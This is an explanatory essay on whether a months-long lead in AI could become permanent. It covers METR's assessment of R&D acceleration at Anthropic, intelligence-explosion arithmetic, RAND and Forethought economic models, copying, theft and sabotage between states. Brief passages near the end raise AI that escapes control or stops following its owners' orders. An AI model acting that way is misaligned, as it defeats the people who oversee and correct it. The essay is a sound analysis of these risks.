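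Chinese companies mostly offer cheap or free models that customers can run wherever they like. Graylin thinks this began more as competition between companies than as a national plan. Alibaba, for example, gave away Qwen to sell cloud services, and DeepSeek released open models to attract researchers. In the longer term, China aims to sell complete packages too, once its own chips are good enough.

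Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes the best historical argument for prioritizing wide adoption. His *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) examines three industrial revolutions and concludes that countries rose more by spreading a general-purpose technology through their whole economy than by inventing it or dominating one new industry. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemistry and much of the new science, but the United States became the leading economy because it trained large numbers of mechanical engineers, who brought machine tools and interchangeable parts into one industry after another. In the 1980s, Japan overtook the United States in making memory chips and consumer electronics, but American companies were better at putting computers to use.

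A slightly worse model can add more to the economy than the best one if more workers use it. For example, if the best model makes each worker who uses it 10% more productive and a fifth of workers use it, the economy gains 2%. If two-fifths of workers use a model that makes them 8% more productive, the economy gains 3.2%.

The American military may be an example of slow adoption. Graylin cites reports that it planned operations against Iran with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then 20 months old, because approval for classified work can take over a year. If those reports are right, the country with the best AI planned these operations with a model well behind Chinese models that anyone could download.

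People often use Ding's argument to predict a Chinese victory, but Ding has also argued that China is much better at producing new technology than at spreading it beyond its leading companies and cities. The historical shifts took decades, so they are weak evidence of what a lead of several months can do. The argument would also fail if the best AI could speed up its own improvement so much that no one else could catch up.

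In *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), Colin Kahl, a former senior official at the US Defense Department, doubts that there will be a single winner. He separates the competition into frontier models, computing power, global standards, and the use of AI in machines such as robots and vehicles. American companies control about 70% of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies about 10%, so the United States could keep its lead in the most advanced services. China could lead in cheap models abroad. It could also lead in factories, since it already installs 54% of the world's new industrial robots, according to Graylin. Kahl does not expect a lead in one area to carry over automatically to the others.

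The areas aren't fully separate, though. A shortage of chips limits how many foreign customers Chinese companies can serve, even if their models are good enough. Open weights partly solve this problem because the customer supplies the chips, but those chips are often American. A country could therefore run a Chinese model on Nvidia chips, and both the Chinese and American governments could count that as a success.

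### When would a lead be permanent?

A large market share is weak evidence of permanence, because customers may simply like the product. In Arthur's terms, a lead has become permanent when three things are true at once:

- New customers choose the leader even though a rival's product would suit them better on its merits.
- The rival can't win them over with any discount it can afford.
- This continues through several generations of products, including at least one in which the leader falls behind technically.

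New customers matter most in judging whether a lead is lasting, because existing ones may stay out of habit for years while the leader loses the market. ChatGPT does badly by this measure, since nearly all the growth in visits over the past year went to Gemini and Claude. Anthropic has led among American businesses for only a few months, and in that time its model has not been clearly worse than its rivals', so its lead is still untested.

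Nvidia's CUDA comes closest to a standard that has kept customers with the first mover. It has been the standard for most of two decades, and companies have turned down cheaper chips because of it. The next two or three years will test whether existing code is what keeps them, as coding agents make that code easy to rewrite. If Nvidia's rivals offer the same computing for 20% less and still can't sell to companies starting new projects, the cause must be something other than old code.

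Governments are likely to stay with their suppliers of chips and data centres longer than with their suppliers of models. A government that has adapted Qwen to its national language can repeat the work with another model for a few million dollars, but one that has spent billions on a data centre will want to use it for at least five years. In that time, a follower six months behind could release many new models. When the chips eventually need replacing, the government can choose a different supplier, unless its engineers and software still work only with the old supplier's chips.

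## AI that does AI research: could a lead of months become final?

In most of the cases so far, a follower eventually gets what the leader had. AI research might be different, because a better model could help its owner build the next one sooner. An *intelligence explosion* is a period in which AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI, which speeds up research further. Bostrom and Aschenbrenner both rely on this possibility to argue that a short lead could be decisive.

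### How a fixed lag becomes a growing gap

Suppose AI lets the leader do research at ten times today's pace. In six months, the leader makes progress that would take five years at today's pace. A follower six months behind, still relying on human researchers, only reaches the level at which the leader automated its research. The follower then automates too and also speeds up tenfold. From then on, the gap stays at five years of progress at today's pace, which either side can now cover in six months.

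After its initial jump, then, the gap keeps growing only if the pace keeps rising. If the pace doubled every six months, the leader would make half a year of today's progress in the first six months, then one year, then two, four and eight. A follower that went through the same stages six months later would end each period behind by the amount the leader had gained in it. If the pace later fell back to today's, the follower would catch up to within half a year of today's progress again. A temporary burst therefore gives the leader a lasting advantage only if the leader uses it, or blocks the follower, before the burst ends.

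Better AI does more research, but each improvement is harder to find than the last. The pace keeps rising only if the first effect outweighs the second. Suppose the first doubling of AI's capability takes 12 months and each further doubling needs twice as much research as the one before. The table compares two assumptions about how much each doubling adds to the research effort.

| Doubling | Months needed if research effort triples each time | Months needed if research effort grows by half each time |
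|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 | 12 |
| 2nd | 8 | 16 |
| 3rd | 5.3 | 21 |
| 4th | 3.6 | 28 |
| 5th | 2.4 | 38 |

If research effort triples with each doubling of capability, the doublings get shorter and shorter, and some physical limit has to stop them within three years. The fourth and fifth together take about six months, so when the leader finishes the fifth, a follower six months behind is two doublings behind, with a quarter of the leader's capability. If effort grows only by half each time, progress slows even though AI still helps with the research.

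### What METR measured at Anthropic

The best public evidence comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test results, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

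METR used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to measure how much faster Anthropic's models were improving. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of the assessment, reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, it got 1.4. That figure may be lower because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, which would make the recent progress look faster than it was.

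METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, and found no shortage of computing power or data holding Anthropic back. But the result applies to well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, and progress on messier work may have been slower. AI also could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life".

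Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. It said these details could help competitors speed up too, so it evidently believes that secrecy protects its lead. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR took no payment, but it depends on AI companies for access, and one member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic.

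In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's staff also examined a report that Anthropic had published in August. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Under Anthropic's safety policy, that threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on the progress it expected from future models.

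METR measured only one company, so none of this shows that Anthropic is pulling away from its followers. Followers also use AI in their research, and some of them use Claude. If progress is twice as fast, a six-month lead equals a year of progress at the old pace, which is a bigger gap but one that followers could still close. In AISI's hacking tests, the lag in months was about the same in December as in July.

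### Will the speed-up feed on itself?

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger increase in research work. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. A model's capability depends on its training compute and on how efficiently its algorithms use that compute. Since training compute did not grow faster than before, progress in algorithms must have become more than twice as fast, perhaps as much as three times as fast.

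Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed of progress rises with the square root of labour, so doubling or tripling it would require researchers to do four to nine times as much work. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra estimates that they would need to do roughly ten times as much. Anthropic's employees have informally put the figure at about 12. If AI's help with research keeps growing as the models improve, Cotra's simplest extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

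Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks AI deserves less of the credit. A company whose researchers work faster has a good reason to give them more computing power for experiments, and METR's 80% doesn't allow for this. Tadepalli uses the formula

speed of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

A company needs 7.4 times as much labour to triple its research speed with labour alone, but only 4.2 times as much if it also doubles its computing power for experiments. Tadepalli estimates that AI's share of the acceleration falls below half in the second case. If that is right, a follower short of chips would fall behind in research even if its model were just as good.

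Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that METR's findings are strong evidence that AI will soon be able to automate AI research, but weaker evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. A doubling of speed rules out the view that a shortage of experiments cancels nearly all the benefit of extra labour, but the shortage could still slow progress later. Davidson thinks it "could go either way", and expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast even if progress doesn't keep accelerating. In that case, a six-month lag would equal 12 to 18 months of progress at the earlier rate.

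### RAND's economic model

A lead in research might also grow through money, since better AI earns more and the earnings pay for more chips. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report, models a leading bloc and a following one to see when an early lead fades and when it grows. The model follows three gaps between them: the quality of their AI technology (x), how widely their economies use it (z) and their hardware (h). Each gap is a natural logarithm, so 0 means that the two sides are level and 0.7 means that the leader has about twice as much. Once the initial advantage has faded, the gaps change at the rates

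dx/dt = a·x + β·min(z, h)

dz/dt = ρ·x + b·z − τ·max(z − h, 0)

dh/dt = μ·y + c·h

where y is the gap in income. The most important number is a. If it is negative, the follower copies the leader and the technology gap closes by itself. At −0.14 it halves every five years. If a is positive, better AI builds better AI and the gap widens by itself.

The other terms link the gaps to each other. Developers learn how to improve AI when it is widely used (β), and better AI gets wider use (ρ). Adoption slows when there isn't enough hardware to support it (τ), and a richer bloc buys more hardware (μ). These links can make a lead grow even when a, b and c are all negative. When hardware is plentiful, this happens if β × ρ is greater than a × b. For example, if a and b are both −0.2 and β and ρ are both 0.9, the lead grows because 0.81 is greater than 0.04. Sytsma calls this a development flywheel.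 In a "hardware moat", the leader instead keeps using its extra income to buy chips faster than the follower can.

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with randomly chosen values and initial leads of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. The summary of *Decisive Economic Advantage* gives these results:

| Result | Figure |
|---|---|
| Runs that reached a hundredfold income gap that was still widening | 40% to 60%, depending on the length of the lead and the speed of investment |
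| Share of those runs that involved AI improving AI | 96% |
| Median time to the hundredfold gap when AI improved AI | about 10 years (3 at the fastest) |
| Runs that got there without AI improving AI | 82 of 4,000 |
| Median time for those runs | about 14.5 years |

The 40% to 60% is not the probability that this will happen. Sytsma drew *a* uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so the technology gap would widen by itself in nearly two-thirds of the runs. That choice of range strongly affects both this result and the 96%.

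The upper limit of 0.5 is a rough calculation. Software progress now adds about 1.4 a year on the logarithmic scale. Sytsma assumes that automated research makes it four times as fast, which adds three times the current rate. He also assumes that half of this extra progress counts towards the economy's technology, and that a quarter of the advantage survives copying. This gives 1.4 × 3 × 0.5 × 0.25, or about 0.5. METR's factor of two gives about 0.17 instead. If the leader's technology starts out 65% better and only *a* matters, the technology gap reaches a hundredfold in 4.4 years at 0.5, and in about 13 years at 0.17.

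The calculation also assumes that only the leader automates its research. A follower six months behind would presumably automate its own six months later, and the advantage would then stop compounding in this way. Sytsma accepts that if catching up gets easier as the gap widens, the gap might grow very large but not without limit.

The model also assumes that AI can replace human labour completely, so that a shortage of workers never limits output. Sytsma finds that relaxing this assumption doesn't necessarily prevent a runaway lead. The model leaves out third countries and alliances, and assumes that the AI does what its owners want.

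Sytsma also tested what a follower could do about a growing lead, and found that acting early with weak measures worked better than waiting to use strong ones. One policy slowed the leader's research and restricted its hardware, but started only when the leader's income was already five times the follower's. It prevented the hundredfold gap in over 90% of cases driven by accumulation, but only 12% of those driven by an intelligence explosion.

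### Can a follower copy its way back?

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) applies similar reasoning to whole economies. Forethought is a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. When two countries grow at the same steady rate, their relative sizes don't change. But if AI and robots can do all the work, a country can turn its output into more workers, and a bigger economy then grows faster. Forethought illustrates this with the equation

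Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k·Y₀·t)

where Y₀ is output at the start and k is the same for every country. Suppose one country starts with an output of 60 and grows at 3% a year, while another starts with 40 and grows at 2%. After 30 years they have 600 and 100, so the ratio between them has gone from 1.5 to 6. Three years later they have 6,000 and about 118, a ratio of 51.

Countries that trade grow more as one economy than as separate ones, so a country would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world. The United States has about a quarter. Forethought thinks a lead in AI could raise that to about 70%, based on how much Britain's share grew in the Industrial Revolution. It also notes that the United States and its allies together already have more than half. The leader would also have to do without foreign suppliers, such as the Dutch company ASML, whose machines are used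 to make advanced chips. Forethought thinks a country might accept a temporary loss of output in return for lasting dominance.

Forethought takes copying more seriously as an obstacle to a lasting lead. A leader has to invent each technology, while followers can buy the product and take it apart. American AI companies would also want to sell their services to factories abroad, because most of the world's workers and machines are outside the United States. German factories, for example, might then use American AI to build the new robots, which would spread the technology. Forethought tentatively concludes that a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop this spread, against the interests of its own companies.

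Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who led the *AI 2027* forecast, thinks copying would be too slow to keep up with an intelligence explosion, because spying, leaks and reverse engineering all happen at human speed. If the leader's research ran at 100 times today's pace and human engineers took a year to copy a new product, the leader would do 100 years' worth of research at today's pace in that year.

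| Follower's speed at copying | Time to copy the product | Leader's progress in that time, at today's pace |
|---|---|---|
| Human speed | 12 months | 100 years |
| 10 times human speed | 5 weeks | 10 years |
| 50 times | 1 week | 2 years |
| 100 times | 4 days | 1 year |

By the time a follower working at human speed finished a copy, it would be far out of date. Kokotajlo also expects fewer leaks, because the secret work would be done by AI systems rather than by staff who could include human spies.

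One reply is that the follower would also have AI, which should speed up copying at least as much as inventing, because copiers start with more clues. Kokotajlo answers that the follower's AI would be six months behind, which at 100 times today's pace amounts to 50 years of progress at today's pace. That would put the follower somewhere in the middle rows of the table.

Whether the lead lasts then depends a lot on when robots transform industry. If AI research speeds up dramatically and levels off before that happens, the follower can get equally good AI and still have years to build factories. If the two overlap, the leader may have most of the world's productive machinery by the time the follower's AI catches up. Kokotajlo expects considerable overlap. But this dispute is about a world in which research runs about 50 times faster than METR's estimate for Anthropic.

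### How far ahead is far enough?

A leader could widen its lead and still not be far enough ahead to dominate its rivals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, imagine AI advancing through numbered levels of capability. AI at level 30 might dominate AI at level 15 but not AI at level 29. In that case, reaching any particular level first doesn't by itself give control.

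The faster AI progresses, the more levels a lead of a given length covers. If a new level takes four months, a six-month lead is one and a half levels. At ten times that pace, it is 15 levels. The argument is therefore strong against the leads companies have today, but much weaker if there is an intelligence explosion.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also give reasons to doubt that anyone will get so far ahead. Returns to extra computing power and data may diminish, which would make it harder to advance the frontier than to catch up with it. But they acknowledge that each generation of AI might find better algorithms for the next and keep progress fast.

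The need for experiments and chips could also slow AI research. If a ten-week project includes two weeks of waiting for experiments to run, it would be only five times as fast even if AI did all the other work instantly. Better AI could choose more informative experiments, but those experiments would still need chips. Sytsma estimates that a chip factory takes 2.5 to 6.5 years to build, and a data centre 1.25 to 5.5 years. A year-long burst of progress would therefore have to run mostly on chips that already existed or were about to arrive, and whoever owned the most of them could run the most AI researchers.

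A follower might also steal the leader's model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale. At the top level, a company can stop even the best-resourced states. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three, and reaching level four or five would take much longer than a few months.

A thief who stole the leader's model would immediately match its capability, including its ability to automate research, but would still need chips to run it. With a third of the leader's chips, the thief could run a third as many AI researchers and a third as many experiments, so by Tadepalli's formula it would progress a third as fast. If the leader worked at ten times today's pace, the thief would fall more than three years of today's progress behind again within six months. A follower with few chips would therefore have to keep stealing to stay level.

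### Sabotage by rivals

A state that expects to fall permanently behind has a reason to stop the leader. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state trying to gain sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, first by hacking and, as a last resort, by attacking its data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think the threat of sabotage could deter states from trying.

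Each month that sabotage stops all the leader's research shortens its lead by a month, however fast the leader was moving before. A six-month stoppage would let a follower six months behind catch up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think there is currently no reliable way to prevent sabotage or a military strike by a powerful state. A leader could reduce the damage by spreading its work over many data centres.

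Another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), models the United States and China as players in a *prisoner's dilemma*. Both economies grow fastest if the two countries cooperate, but each country does better by choosing sabotage whatever the other does, so both choose it. Adding powerful new weapons or the option of striking first to the model makes the conflict worse, while adding shared dangers, such as AI that escapes control, can make cooperation worthwhile.

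The threat works only if rivals can tell when to act. METR's staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and were still unsure how fast the company was accelerating. A foreign intelligence service would probably know less. A rival that waits for clear evidence may act too late, as in Sytsma's simulations. Rivals therefore have an incentive to act early, when they are most likely to be wrong.

Rivals might even attack over an advantage that the leader could never have gained. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, doubt that decisive strategic advantage is technically possible, but point out that a rival only has to believe in it to consider a preventive war. They suggest that the United States could promise never to use AI to threaten another country's survival, and back this up with rules for its models and its military. Such a promise would be hard to believe, because a government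 might break it once its rivals were weak, or a later government might have different aims. Opinions on the risk of preventive conflict vary widely. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and colleagues among those who consider it most likely, and Burdette and colleagues (2025) among those who consider it least likely.

### From a growing lead to control over others

Even a hundredfold advantage in income does not guarantee control. The American economy is roughly a thousand times the size of North Korea's, but North Korea still has its nuclear weapons. Sytsma's model measures income, not military power, so a run that ends in a hundredfold gap could leave the follower poor but independent.

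Kokotajlo argues that if everything moved 100 times faster, a six-month lead would be like having weapons 50 years ahead of an enemy's, enough for a small country to defeat a large one. This is plausible if the leader has built the weapons. Fifty years of progress in a data centre produces designs, which an army can't use without factories, materials and some testing. If the first useful quantity of new weapons takes a year to build and the follower gets similar designs after six months, the leader will have a year's production when the follower has half a year's. That may be enough to win a conventional war, but a nuclear-armed follower could still retaliate.

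The leader also has to control its own AI. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down and warned that self-improving AI "could outrun our ability to understand and control these systems". A leader that stops for three months to make its AI safe while its rivals continue will see a six-month lead shrink to three. If it doesn't stop, it may end up with a system that is far ahead of every rival's but won't follow its orders.
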